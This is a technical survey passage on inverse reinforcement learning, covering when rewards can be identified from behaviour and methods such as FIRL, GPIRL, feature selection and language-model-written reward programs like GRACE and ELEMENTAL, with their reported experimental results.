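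No number of environments is enough to identify a person's reward if the state includes something they cannot influence, such as the weather. A driver may hate rain, but if rain makes every route equally unpleasant, this never affects which one they choose. The inferred reward may still predict what someone will do in a new environment, even if it is wrong about what they value. Rolland and colleagues tested a grid with wind, where the reward stayed ambiguous however many experts they observed. After they had observed four experts who faced different winds, any reward that fitted all four also produced optimal behaviour under new wind patterns.

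### Choosing where to watch

Changing the environment often costs less than collecting another demonstration. A robotics laboratory, for example, can vary an object's friction far more easily than it can pay a skilled operator for another hour. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore let the learner choose the dynamics for each new demonstration. Their method first cycles through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment where a demonstration would reveal most about the parts of the reward that earlier ones left uncertain.

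After the first phase, the largest shortfall across the available environments provably falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. This rate does not depend on how many environments are available. In an environment outside the set, an additional error can remain because of parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveals. More demonstrations in the available environments can't reduce this error. The theorems assume a linear reward with known features and a known level of randomness in the expert's choices.

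In a test with 100 small mazes, active selection without the first phase needed 20 demonstrations to perform as well as simple rotation did with 100. The full method caught up with this shortened version after about 60 demonstrations, so the first phase seems longer than necessary. The learner often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that all the reachable cells were worth the same.

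Villin and colleagues also measured the worst shortfall in 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations (lower is better). When the training environments differed from one another to varying degrees, active selection scored 12.6 and rotation 19.6. When they were all about equally different, the gap almost vanished, at 2.9 against 3.2. In the first test, IRL from a single environment scored 24.4, worse than behaviour cloning from a single environment at 20.0. Learning a reward improved transfer in that test only when the demonstrations came from several environments.

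None of these savings came from readability, because the reward in these tests had a separate weight for each state and action, and nobody could read those weights as a short statement of values.

### Fewer features, fewer rewards that fit

Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of chosen features reduces ambiguity because most of the competing rewards cannot be written that way. Rolland and colleagues demonstrated this with an economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity changes for reasons beyond its control. When the reward could take any value for each pairing of 400 states and 20 actions, two environments gave a matrix rank of 552, short of the 799 needed to identify it. They then restricted the reward to a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, and the same two environments were enough to identify all three weights exactly, with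 no unknown constant.

In that model the three features were correct by construction. An analyst of real behaviour cannot be sure the features are right, and a list that is too short can still produce a unique answer. If we leave minutes out of the driver's reward, the only turn cost that fits the 80% is 0.462, but the driver may still care about time. This model predicts that the driver will choose the 15-minute route over the 10-minute one 61% of the time, when the true figure might be 15%.

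A unique set of weights is only as trustworthy as the reasons for leaving other features out. An analyst can add the omitted features a critic would name and check whether the weights are still unique. If they are not, the original weights partly reflect the choice of features.

### A wrong model of how people decide

So far the driver has chosen as the maximum-entropy model assumes. Suppose instead that on 30% of mornings the driver is half asleep and picks a route at random. Of every 100 trips, 80 use route B, and 15 of those 80 happen on the random mornings. On the other 70 mornings the driver takes B 65 times, or 93%, so B's reward advantage must be 2.56 instead of 1.386. If each minute lowers the reward by 0.5, a turn then lowers it as much as 2.4 minutes do, instead of 1.6. More trips on A and B would not expose the error, because both accounts predict that the driver takes B 80% of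 the time.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that an analyst cannot, in general, learn both a person's reward and their way of deciding from the same record of behaviour, even with a preference for simple explanations. This is because many combinations of a reward and a decision process explain the same behaviour (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, *Supervised Reward Inference*, 2025). A driver who takes B four days in five may dislike turns and usually choose the better route, like turns and usually choose the worse one, or value nothing and act out of habit.

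The analyst cannot choose between these accounts by picking the simplest. Saying that a person dislikes an option and chooses what they like least takes hardly any more description than saying that they like it and choose what they like most, and an explanation based on habit needs no reward at all. The analyst has to add an assumption about rationality, such as that people tend to choose what they prefer. This assumption is easy to accept for a commute but much harder to accept for someone trying to stop smoking.

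Two papers by Skalse and Abate examine how close to the truth such an assumption must be. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) gives an exact condition for an error to be harmless. The person must behave as the assumed model would under some reward equivalent to the true one for the purpose at hand. If the purpose is only to find the best policy, the condition is fairly mild. Schwarzer and colleagues give the example of Boltzmann rationality, a model in which better actions are exponentially more likely. This model leads to the right optimal policies if people take the best action most often, whatever the pattern of their mistakes. The sleepy driver meets this condition, so a navigation system would still correctly recommend B over A, but its value for a turn in minutes would be wrong.

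*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures errors in the inferred reward with a distance that is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild mistakes in the assumed model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the reward.

A shaping term cancels out only under the discount factor in its formula. If the person's discount factor is 0.95 and the analyst assumes 0.9, a term that has no effect on the person's behaviour leaves 0.05 · Φ(s′) in the analyst's calculation. This remainder can be arbitrarily large because Φ can be. That is a worst case, and restricting the reward to a short list of features excludes most such terms. A readable reward should therefore suffer less from this error than an unrestricted one, if its features are the right ones.

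People also change while others observe them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) considers a viewer who is still discovering which films they like. In one model, the viewer's average loss from imperfect choices shrinks to zero over time. Guessing that the viewer's latest choice is their favourite then works well, with a total loss at most one unit above the limit on the viewer's own total loss. But no method can guarantee a good estimate of how much the viewer likes the other films, because a fast learner stops choosing them before the choices reveal how bad they are. In a second model, the viewer's estimates become accurate but their choices keep some Boltzmann noise. Counting how often the viewer chooses each film then recovers the relative rewards.

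### Reporting the doubt

A method can return every reward that fits, called the feasible reward set, instead of a single reward. If the driver's two costs must lie between 0 and 1, the set is a segment of the line, with minute costs from 0 to 0.81 and turn costs from 0.46 to 1. Under all these rewards, the driver dislikes turns. Their predictions are also fairly close for the case where roadworks add a turn to route A, with the driver taking B on 86% to 92% of trips. For the choice between the 10-minute and 15-minute routes, the predicted share of trips on the longer one ranges from 5% to 61%, so the record is not enough to predict that choice.

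Feasible sets can also be recovered without a detailed model of the demonstrators' mistakes. Kim and colleagues only require a limit on how much reward each imperfect demonstrator loses. They constructed cases in which a maximum-entropy method and a method based on ranking the demonstrators both keep a fixed error, even when the demonstrators' combined behaviour is arbitrarily close to optimal. Their own method recovers the right set in these cases, but it depends on the limits being correct. A limit that is too strict can exclude the real reward, and one that is too generous leaves a large set that includes useless rewards, such as one that is the same everywhere. An algorithm that must pick one reward from the set needs a further rule, which reintroduces an assumption that the demonstrations cannot support.

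Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL assigns each reward a probability. It starts from a prior, the probability of each reward before any observation, and updates it with the demonstrations. If all costs between 0 and 1 are equally probable at first, thousands of trips between A and B still leave the minute cost spread evenly from 0 to 0.81. The full distribution shows this spread, which the average of 0.40 alone would hide. But the distribution's shape along the line comes entirely from the prior. The method also assumes that the decision model is correct, so with the sleepy driver the distribution would settle around the wrong line and look just as certain.

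Schwarzer and colleagues replace the assumed decision model with data. They collect behaviour from tasks where the reward is known and train a network to predict rewards from behaviour. For drivers, this could mean asking people to take the fastest route on some days and the one with the fewest turns on others, then recording what they do, including their mistakes. The method came close to the best possible score on an existing benchmark of flawed behaviour. However, the reward it produces is an unreadable neural network, and the method works only if new drivers make the same kinds of mistakes as the drivers in the training data.

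## Simulation experiments that select readable features

In the examples so far, the analyst chose the features, minutes and turns, before looking at any trips, and the weights were only as trustworthy as that choice. Some methods find the features as well as the weights. They start with many simple candidates and keep or combine the few that the behaviour seems to depend on. Researchers have tested these methods mainly in simulation, where they write the true reward themselves and can measure how far a learned reward falls short of it.

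A useful feature is often a combination of simpler ones. Suppose the driver minds turns only in heavy traffic, so a turn in heavy traffic has a reward of −1, while turns in light traffic and straight roads in heavy traffic have a reward of 0. No weighted sum of "turn" and "heavy traffic" fits these rewards, because both weights must be 0 to fit the last two cases, and then a turn in heavy traffic also gets a reward of 0. The reward function needs a third feature, "turn in heavy traffic", with a weight of −1.

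### Growing features on a tree

Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced FIRL, a method that builds such combinations. Someone first supplies a large collection of simple components, for example whether the nearest police car is within two car lengths. FIRL starts with no features of its own and repeats two steps:

1. Fit a reward. FIRL gives every state a score, on the condition that the demonstrated actions come out best. Many sets of scores meet this condition, and a quadratic programme (which minimises a squared error under linear constraints) picks the set closest to a weighted sum of the current features.
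2. Build features. FIRL grows a regression tree that predicts these scores through yes-or-no questions about the components. Each leaf at the end of a branch becomes a feature, which holds in a state only if every answer along the branch holds there.

In the traffic example, the tree would first separate turns from straight roads, then split the turns by traffic. The leaf for a turn in heavy traffic would get a score of −1 and the other two leaves 0. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that FIRL looks for a minimal tree that keeps the reward consistent with the demonstrated behaviour, so the tree should leave out components that make no difference.

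Levine and colleagues tested FIRL on a simulated three-lane highway with two kinds of demonstrator. Both drive fast, but the "lawful" one limits its speed in the right lane and the "outlaw" one limits its speed near police cars. They then tested each method's driving on a new stretch of highway. The results for the lawful driver are below, with speed in multiples of the speed of traffic.

| Method | Actions predicted wrongly | Distance from the demonstrator's feature expectations | Average speed |
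|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0% | 0 | 2.41 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.31 |
| MMPBoost, started with a relevant speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.41 |
| Maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.07 |
| Abbeel and Ng's algorithm | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.05 |

Maximum margin planning and Abbeel and Ng's algorithm only weight the components they are given, and their cars drove too slowly because many of those components were irrelevant. MMPBoost also constructs features, by training classifiers to distinguish the demonstrator's path from the best path under the current reward. Its car matched the demonstrator's average speed exactly, but sometimes by speeding in the right lane. FIRL predicted individual actions barely better than MMPBoost, but its feature expectations were more than three times as close to the demonstrator's. Levine and colleagues suggest that FIRL came closer because its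 fitting step uses every state, while MMPBoost's classifiers compare only two paths at a time.

FIRL's first step treats every demonstrated action as the best one available, so if the demonstrator makes a mistake, FIRL has to find a reward function that makes the mistake optimal. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) also points out that FIRL does not suit continuous states and needs hand-engineered components.

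### Learning how relevant each feature is

In 2011, Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, gave up both the tree and the perfect demonstrator. Their method, GPIRL, assumes that the demonstrator chooses according to the maximum-entropy model and represents the reward as a Gaussian process. This is a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. A formula called the kernel defines what counts as similar:

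k(x, y) = β · exp(−½ · Σ λₖ(xₖ − yₖ)²)

Here x and y are the feature values of two states, β sets how much rewards vary overall, and λₖ is the relevance of feature k. If two states differ only in one feature, by 3, and that feature has a relevance of 1, the exponential is 0.01, so their rewards can be quite unrelated. If the relevance is 0.01, the exponential is 0.96, so they must have nearly the same reward.

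GPIRL searches for the rewards and relevances that maximise the sum of two log probabilities. The first measures how well the rewards explain the recorded actions, and the second how plausible the rewards are under the kernel, favouring simple kernels. A penalty equal to the sum of log(1 + λₖ) pushes the relevance of unhelpful features towards zero. The search can get stuck at a local optimum, so Levine and colleagues restarted it several times from random points when they used a more flexible kernel.

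"Learning Readable Reward Functions from Few Demonstrations to Model User Behaviour" compares the methods with different numbers of demonstrations on objectworld, a 32 × 32 grid with coloured objects scattered over it. A cell within 3 steps of the first colour has a positive reward if it is also within 2 steps of the second colour, and a negative reward otherwise. As with turns and traffic, no weighted sum of the two conditions can represent this reward. The demonstrator chose imperfectly, and each method received between 4 and 128 demonstrations, each a path of 8 steps.

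With 16 or more paths, GPIRL consistently learned rewards that led to behaviour as good as the true reward did. Sixteen paths contain only 128 decisions, in a grid of 1,024 cells, though GPIRL was also given the probabilities of where each action would move the demonstrator. The maximum-entropy method that used a weighted sum improved with more paths but could not express the exception for the second colour. FIRL also improved but still did worse than GPIRL, probably because it treated the demonstrator's mistakes as deliberate choices. In one example, it learned an overly complicated reward under which those mistakes would have been optimal. Adding irrelevant colours, up to 12 in all, worsened GPIRL's results only slightly when it had 32 paths.

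In the highway experiment, the demonstrator drove as fast as possible but slowed down near police, and the methods learned from 2 to 64 drives of 32 steps each. With yes-or-no features, GPIRL was only modestly better than the other methods on the highways where it learned, but much better on new ones. Levine and colleagues conclude that the other methods had found a reasonable reward but expressed it in the wrong features. This result is more worrying for anyone who wants to read a reward, because checking those rewards only on the original highways would have shown little wrong with them. With up to 16 drives by people, GPIRL performed about as well as with simulated ones. The researchers say they deliberately chose tasks that are hard for weighted sums, and they expect the ordinary maximum-entropy method to do about as well as GPIRL when someone already knows good features.

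GPIRL is accurate, but its reward functions are hard to read. The relevances show which features matter, but they are never negative, so they do not show whether being near a police car is good or bad. They also do not show how that effect depends on speed. GPIRL scores a state by its similarity to a set of reference states, which includes every state in the demonstrations. An analyst can draw the reward as a map if only two features are relevant, but this is impractical with five or six.

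*Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) returned to FIRL's logical combinations but inferred a probability distribution over them. On objectworld, the method matched GPIRL's accuracy with 4 readable features, whereas FIRL had produced 21. It used fewer features partly because a state can have several of them at once but falls into only one leaf of FIRL's tree. Two of the 4 features mistakenly depended on a third colour that had no role in the true reward. One lowered the reward of certain cells by a further 7.29 if they lay less than 9 steps from that colour, and the other added 0.51 to every cell farther away. A person who knows the task can find these two features in the list and delete them, but GPIRL produces no such list. On the highway, however, the method was slightly less accurate than GPIRL.

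### Choosing among products of state variables

People already understand features such as police cars and colours, but a simulated robot's state is a list of positions, angles and velocities, and people may not know which combinations matter. In *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*, Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues (2024) built rewards from such lists for the simulated robots Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant. Each robot's true reward is a bonus for moving forward minus a penalty for high torque.

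The candidate features are the state variables themselves and all products of two or three of them, including squares and cubes. The averages of these features are moments that determine the state's mean, covariance and skewness, so a policy that matches them reproduces the broad shape of the demonstrator's distribution over states. HalfCheetah's 17 state variables give 1,139 candidates, and Ant's 27 give 4,059.

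To choose among the candidates, one would like to know the reward of each recorded trajectory. Baimukashev and colleagues use a substitute. Under the maximum-entropy model, a trajectory's log probability equals its reward minus a constant, so a probability can stand in for the unknown reward. They estimate it from the demonstrations with

log P(trajectory) = log P(s₁) + Σ [log P(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) − log P(sₜ)]

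The densities come from kernel density estimation, which puts a small bump of probability at each recorded state, or pair of consecutive states, and adds up the bumps. The resulting pseudo-label is high for trajectories typical of the demonstrations. The researchers also add some poor trajectories from a briefly trained policy and give them labels from the bottom tenth of the demonstrator's range.

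These labels are rough. A state may be common in the data because the demonstrator sought it out, or because gravity or the starting position put the body there. For HalfCheetah, the density of two consecutive states is defined over 34 dimensions, and a few hundred thousand points at most are too few to cover that space.

An F-test then ranks the candidates separately by how well each feature's total over a trajectory predicts the label. For N trajectories, the F-statistic is (N − 2)r²/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between that total and the label. With 150 trajectories, a correlation of 0.5 gives 49 and one of 0.2 gives 6. The method keeps the highest-ranking features and sets their weights with maximum-entropy IRL. Fitting all 1,139 candidates jointly to the labels of so few trajectories would mostly fit noise. But when candidates are tested separately, a feature that matters only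 in combination with others can rank low and be dropped before the weights are set.

The table gives the average return, measured with the true reward, of policies trained on each learned reward. The networks in AIRL and GAIL had 609 parameters.

| Body | Weights in the readable reward | Return with selected features | AIRL | GAIL | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 10 | 2,110 | 1,289 | 628 | 2,901 |
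| HalfCheetah | 12 | 5,514 | 5,264 | 2,186 | 6,806 |
| Walker2d | 16 | 3,108 | 1,856 | 872 | 4,242 |
| Ant | 20 | 2,236 | −1,189 | −389 | 1,970 |

The short rewards beat both adversarial methods on all four bodies, but on HalfCheetah the lead over AIRL was only 5%. On Hopper and Walker2d, the learner still reached only about 73% of the demonstrator's return. On Ant, the learner scored higher than the demonstrator, but the difference means little because both scores had standard deviations above 900. AIRL did even worse on Ant than the −777 that Baimukashev and colleagues got from randomly chosen features. Its training seems to have failed, so the result is weak evidence about what a neural reward can represent.

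The gain from selecting features also varied. On Walker2d, the selected features gave a return of 3,108, far above the 1,157 from the 17 plain state variables and the 1,233 from features designed by hand. On HalfCheetah, the selected features gave 5,514, not far above the 4,923 from plain state variables and the 4,991 from hand-designed features.

An earlier paper, *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024), tested more directly whether discarding candidates helps. It used products of at most two variables as candidates, with a similar ranking, on three small control problems. In CartPole, where a cart keeps a pole upright for up to 500 steps, the cart averaged 115 steps with all 14 candidates and 455 with the selected ones. The full set did about as well as the selected one on the other two problems, a pendulum and a two-link arm.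 Hand-picked features failed completely on the arm, despite repeated attempts to find good ones.

None of these experiments used only a few demonstrations. According to the appendix of the paper on the four bodies, the method learned from 150 trajectories per body, or 100 for Hopper, and the CartPole study used 100 to 200. The researchers generated all of these trajectories with policies trained on the true reward, so none came from people. Baimukashev and colleagues argue, plausibly, that a reward with so few weights needs less data than an adversarial network. But they report results for only one number of demonstrations per body, so the experiment does not show how quickly either approach gets worse with less data.

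### Reading and editing the result

For HalfCheetah, the method produced this reward, where s₀ to s₁₆ are the 17 state variables:

R = (1.59 − 0.03s₀ + 0.57s₁₁ − 0.06s₁₆ + 0.21s₀² + 0.21s₀s₁₁)s₈ + (0.31s₁ − 0.38s₂ − 0.83s₀s₂)s₆ − 1.24s₉² + 1.03s₁₀²s₅ + 0.57s₁s₃

Across 150 of the demonstrator's trajectories, the total of this reward had a correlation of 0.78 with the total true reward, even though the state contains neither the distance travelled nor the torques. That leaves about two fifths of the variation in the true reward unexplained (0.78² ≈ 0.61). All these trajectories came from a skilled runner, so the correlation is weak evidence of how the formula would score a body that stumbles or lies on its back.

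The most recognisable variable is s₈, the forward velocity, which appears in half of the twelve terms. Baimukashev and colleagues changed its weight to check that a person can edit the reward. Doubling the weight gave an average speed of 0.17 (standard deviation 0.18) and halving it gave 0.09 (0.08), compared with 0.12 (0.10) for the demonstrator. Both changes are in the right direction, but each standard deviation is at least as large as the 0.08 gap between the fast and slow versions. The averages could still differ reliably if the standard deviations reflect how speed varies within a stride. This is hard to judge because the paper doesn't report the number of runs. It also compares the edited versions with the demonstrator instead of with a policy trained on the unedited formula, so some of the change may come from imperfect learning.

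Editing the formula is also more laborious here than for the driver, because the simulated body needs a newly trained policy after each change. The effect of a change is harder to predict because the weight on forward velocity (s₈) depends on other variables. The method standardises the variables, so 0 means average and −3 means three standard deviations below average. When all other variables are average, the weight on s₈ is 1.59, but it falls to −0.12 when s₁₁ is −3, so the formula then penalises faster running.

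### Explicit features and meaningful ones

A feature is explicit if someone can write it down and calculate it. It is meaningful if a person can recognise what it measures and judge whether the demonstrator is likely to care about it. "Turn in heavy traffic" is both, and the driver can confirm or object to it without any mathematics.

In the simulator's standard ordering, the term −0.83s₀s₂s₆ multiplies body height by the angles of the back thigh and front shin. When all three are one standard deviation above average, it subtracts 0.83 from the reward. Moving any one of them to one standard deviation below average turns this penalty into a bonus of 0.83, and moving a second turns it back into a penalty. No one could tell from this term whether the demonstrator prefers a high body or a bent leg. A reader can trace the score to its parts, which is half of what readability requires, but the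 parts do not correspond to anything a person could endorse.

Even the simpler terms are easy to misread. Baimukashev and colleagues describe s₂ as the angular velocity of a joint and connect its negative weight with the torque penalty in the true reward. They also describe s₉ as an angular velocity, and find its penalty sensible because the body should mainly run forwards. In the standard ordering, s₂ is the angle of the back thigh and s₉ is the body's vertical velocity. A penalty on bouncing up and down would also be sensible, so either reading of s₉ seems plausible. The error does not affect the returns, but it shows how easily people can explain a formula incorrectly when its variables are numbered instead of named.

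The F-test ranks candidate features only by how well they predict the labels, so it does not favour meaningful ones. Other ways of finding features have the same limitation. *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli, needs no list of candidates. It computes features from the demonstrator's policy, using the fact that small changes to an optimal policy cannot improve its reward, but the resulting functions have no names. In *GRACE* (2025), a language model writes the reward as a program. The code it produced for Hopper adds a bonus when "feature 5" is positive, because that feature is usually positive in the demonstrator's states.

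The more recent *IR³* (2026) starts from a trained reward network. It records the activations in the network's second-to-last layer and trains a second network to reconstruct each of them from a small number of active units. The training penalises reconstructions that change the reward, so the units have to preserve the information the reward depends on. Unlike FIRL, *IR³* learns the reward first and the features afterwards. Someone still has to work out what each unit represents.

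An analyst could require meaningful features by allowing only candidates that already have names. In the experiments on the four bodies, restricting the reward to plain state variables such as height and forward velocity lowered the return by 11% on HalfCheetah and 63% on Walker2d, compared with the selected products. The analyst could also let people teach the features directly, as *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* proposes, so that a person has given each one a meaning before the method learns any weights.

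## Experiments with rewards written as programs

A reward can also be written as source code. A single `if` statement can express a turn in heavy traffic, which no weighted sum of turns and traffic can. A program can also use information from earlier steps, so it could reward a driver for alternating strictly between routes A and B. Code is easier to read than a formula in s₀ and s₈ because programmers give their variables descriptive names.

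Programs are harder to fit than weights, though. Changing one condition can change the scores of thousands of situations, so there is no smooth gradient to follow towards a better program. Researchers have dealt with this by asking a person to write most of the program in advance, or by having a language model propose many versions and keeping the best.

### Demonstrations that fill in the blanks

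In *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (Zhou and Li, 2021), a person writes an outline of the reward, called a sketch, which lists the events that matter and leaves most of the amounts blank. One task is a small grid world where the learner has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. The sketch can make rewards depend on earlier events, so that dropping the key, for example, changes the reward only if the learner has not yet unlocked the door.

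The amounts are easy to get wrong. If picking up the key earns 1 and dropping it loses 0.5, the learner gains 0.5 each time it picks the key up and drops it again, and may never go on to the door. To prevent this, the person can constrain the blanks, for example by requiring that no event earn more than reaching the goal, or that dropping an unused key lose at least as much as picking it up earns.

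The demonstrations then determine the amounts that fill the blanks in the person's outline. The method trains a policy on its current best guess of these amounts, while a neural network learns to distinguish the policy's trajectories from the demonstrations, much as in GAIL. The method adjusts the amounts to make the two harder for the network to tell apart.

On the key-and-door task and a task with several rooms, Zhou and Li reduced the number of demonstrations from 10 to 1 without slowing the learner down. On their hardest task, where boxes hide the keys and balls block the doors, 6 demonstrations worked about as well as 10, but performance dropped sharply with fewer than 6. GAIL failed on the two easier tasks, but it had no outline to start from.

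The method needs little data because whoever wrote the outline has already decided what matters. In a larger version of the key-and-door task, much of the improvement came from the outline. Zhou and Li filled its blanks with random amounts that met the constraints, and the learner still did better than with the task's own reward, which is given only at the goal. The learned amounts worked best. In the task with several rooms, random amounts did worse than the task's own reward, so the improvement there depended on the demonstrations.

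### A model that writes the features

In *ELEMENTAL*, Chen, Moorman and Gombolay (2025) had GPT-4o, rather than a person, write the features and used IRL to set the weights. They argue that language models are good at recognising what matters in a task but poor at making numerical trade-offs between its parts.

GPT-4o received the code that defines the robot's state, a written description of the task, and pictures from a demonstration, and returned a Python function that computes the features. Training then adjusted the feature weights in proportion to the gap between the demonstrator's feature totals and the learner's, as in the example with two routes. After training, GPT-4o received both sets of totals and revised the features, and the cycle repeated.

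Chen and colleagues tested this method on nine simulated robot tasks, using five demonstrations per task from trained policies. On a four-legged "ant", IRL scored 0.88 without GPT-4o's features and 8.49 with them, while training on the true reward scored 7.00. These figures are the best of three runs, so they make every method look better than its average run would. The new method also beat EUREKA on eight of the nine tasks. In EUREKA, a language model writes the whole reward from a description without seeing demonstrations.

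Part of EUREKA's success may come from GPT-4o having memorised the simulator's reward code, which was public before the model's training data ended. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the task so that the ant had to run backwards. EUREKA's score fell from 6.88 to 5.62, while their own method's score rose to 9.30.

The pictures' contribution is less clear. Replacing them with pictures of random behaviour lowered the score for opening a cabinet from 0.36 to 0, but raised the score for balancing a pole from 234 to 269. GPT-4o also read a description of each task, so the experiment does not show how well it could have worked out the goal from demonstrations alone.

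### A model that writes the whole program

*GRACE*, which researchers at Apple released in October 2025 and revised in January 2026, leaves both the features and the amounts to a language model. In the experiments, the model received no description of the environment and no access to the true reward. Where a task comes with an instruction, such as "go to the red ball", the reward program can read it. The method has four steps:

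1. Write first versions. The language model sees some expert trajectories and writes several Python functions that should give high scores to the expert's states and low scores to the rest. A policy that acts at random supplies the negative examples.
2. Score each program. Its fitness is the average of log D over the expert states plus the average of log(1 − D) over the negative ones. D is AIRL's discriminator, exp(r)/(exp(r) + π), with the program's reward r in place of the neural network's score.
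3. Mutate the better programs. The model receives a program's code together with states that it scored wrongly and the rewards it gave them, and writes a corrected version. The search favours fitter programs as parents and keeps only the fittest of the old and new ones.
4. Collect new data. The method trains a policy on the best program for a limited time and adds the policy's trajectories to the negative examples. If the policy has found a way to earn reward without doing the task, the next round of mutations can close the loophole.

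If a program separates the examples correctly but a policy trained on it still fails, the model also receives complete expert trajectories with the reward at each step. It must then rewrite the program so that the reward rises steadily towards the goal.

A small example with the driver shows how a mutation works. Suppose the first program is:

```python
def reward(step):
    score = -0.4 * step.minutes
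    if step.is_turn:
        score -= 1.0
    return score
```

The driver's record contains a one-minute turn on a quiet street. A randomly driven car has made a one-minute turn in heavy traffic. Both get −0.4 − 1.0 = −1.4, so the program cannot tell them apart. The language model sees both steps with their scores and changes the condition:

```python
    if step.is_turn and step.traffic == "heavy":
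        score -= 1.0
```

The quiet turn now scores −0.4 and the turn in traffic still scores −1.4. If the policy gives each action a probability π of 0.5, the fitness on these two steps rises from −1.51 to −0.96, and the new version replaces the old one. The driver can read the new condition and confirm it or object that the real problem is turning across oncoming cars.

### Results in grid worlds

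BabyAI is a set of grid-world tasks with written instructions. The Apple researchers used 20 levels, three of which they invented so that no language model could have seen them. A program that solves the levels perfectly supplied the demonstrations. *GRACE* used 8 expert trajectories per task and GAIL used 2,000. With only 8 trajectories, GAIL's success rate was close to zero on most tasks. The table gives the success rates of policies trained on each reward.

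| Task | True reward | Reward program, 8 demonstrations | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoToRedBall | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| OpenTwoDoors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| GoToDoor | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| OpenDoorLoc | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| PickupLoc | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| PlaceBetween (new) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| SortColors (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| OpenMatchingDoor (new) | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
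| All tasks together | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.31 |

On some tasks, training with the program produced a better policy than training with the true reward. The learner receives the true reward only when it finishes the task, whereas a program can also reward progress towards finishing.

The results on the new levels are less encouraging. On two of them, the learner learned almost nothing even with the true reward, so those levels tell us little about the programs. The only level that was both new to the language model and learnable was OpenMatchingDoor, where the learner has to open the door whose colour matches a key. The learner succeeded 79% of the time with the true reward and only 35% with the program.

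The failure is more worrying because the programs reached an accuracy of 1.0 on the recorded data for every level, meaning that all the expert's states scored higher than all the negative ones. A policy in training reaches states that neither the expert nor the random policy visited, and a program can score those states wrongly. A program can also identify the goal correctly but give the learner too little guidance on how to reach it.

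The Apple researchers describe two such errors. For OpenTwoDoors, the model often proposed a reward that ignored the order in which the learner opened the doors. For SortColors, it sometimes rewarded picking up and dropping both balls, regardless of where they landed. A random policy seldom opens two doors in the wrong order, so nothing in the data contradicted the mistake. Adding one suitable negative example can correct it, but someone has to think of that example or a policy has to produce it by chance. The BabyAI experiments left out step 4, which might have produced the example.

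BabyAI also tests only a narrow kind of inference. Each episode ends when the learner succeeds, so the researchers counted only the last state of each expert trajectory as a positive example. Eight demonstrations therefore provide only eight positive examples, each of a finished task. These can be enough to recognise the goal, but they don't show how the expert weighs one thing against another, as the driver does with minutes and turns.

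The comparison with GAIL is also uneven. The reward program reads the grid as a table of codes for each object's type, colour and direction. GAIL's reward network was a small vision-language model that scored images of the grid, so it had to learn to extract this information from pixels. A network given the same codes would have been a fairer baseline.

The programs also benefited from what GPT-4o had already learned about colours, doors and how to write a search for the nearest ball. The Apple researchers attribute the small number of demonstrations needed partly to this knowledge. It helps anyone who has little data, but it came from an enormous amount of text and may be much weaker for an individual's unusual preferences than for red balls.

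### Simulated bodies and a phone

The MuJoCo experiments, on simulated walking bodies, give the neural methods a better chance because both sides work with numerical states. Here the researchers used all four steps and repeated data collection 10 times. They also tried a second language model, the open-weight Qwen3-Coder-30B. The table shows average returns over five runs.

| Body | True reward | Program by GPT-4o | Program by Qwen3-Coder-30B | GAIL, 10 trajectories | GAIL, 200 trajectories | AIRL, 200 trajectories |
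|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,106 | 1,902 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 2,229 | 790 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 6,085 | 3,871 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 5,921 | 4,772 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

The programs beat GAIL with 10 trajectories on every simulated body. With 200 trajectories, GAIL was about as good on Hopper, Walker and Ant, given how much the runs varied, and clearly better on Humanoid. So the programs' main advantage here is that they need fewer demonstrations. AIRL scored respectably on Ant, which supports the suspicion that its training failed in the experiment by Baimukashev and colleagues, although the simulators differ.

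The method needs fewer demonstrations but more computation. Each task took about 2,000 calls to a language model on average, and policies also had to be trained between rounds. To help the model with numerical states, the researchers let it write a function that compares expert and learner on each state variable, using means, percentiles and similar statistics. They suspect that the programs fell behind on Humanoid because the model struggled to reason about Humanoid's long lists of numbers as text.

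Today's coding models are far stronger than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and might well do better on Humanoid and need fewer than 2,000 calls. But the much smaller Qwen model did as well as GPT-4o on these bodies, so model strength may not have been the main limit. A better model also cannot determine whether the order of two doors matters if the demonstrations fit both readings.

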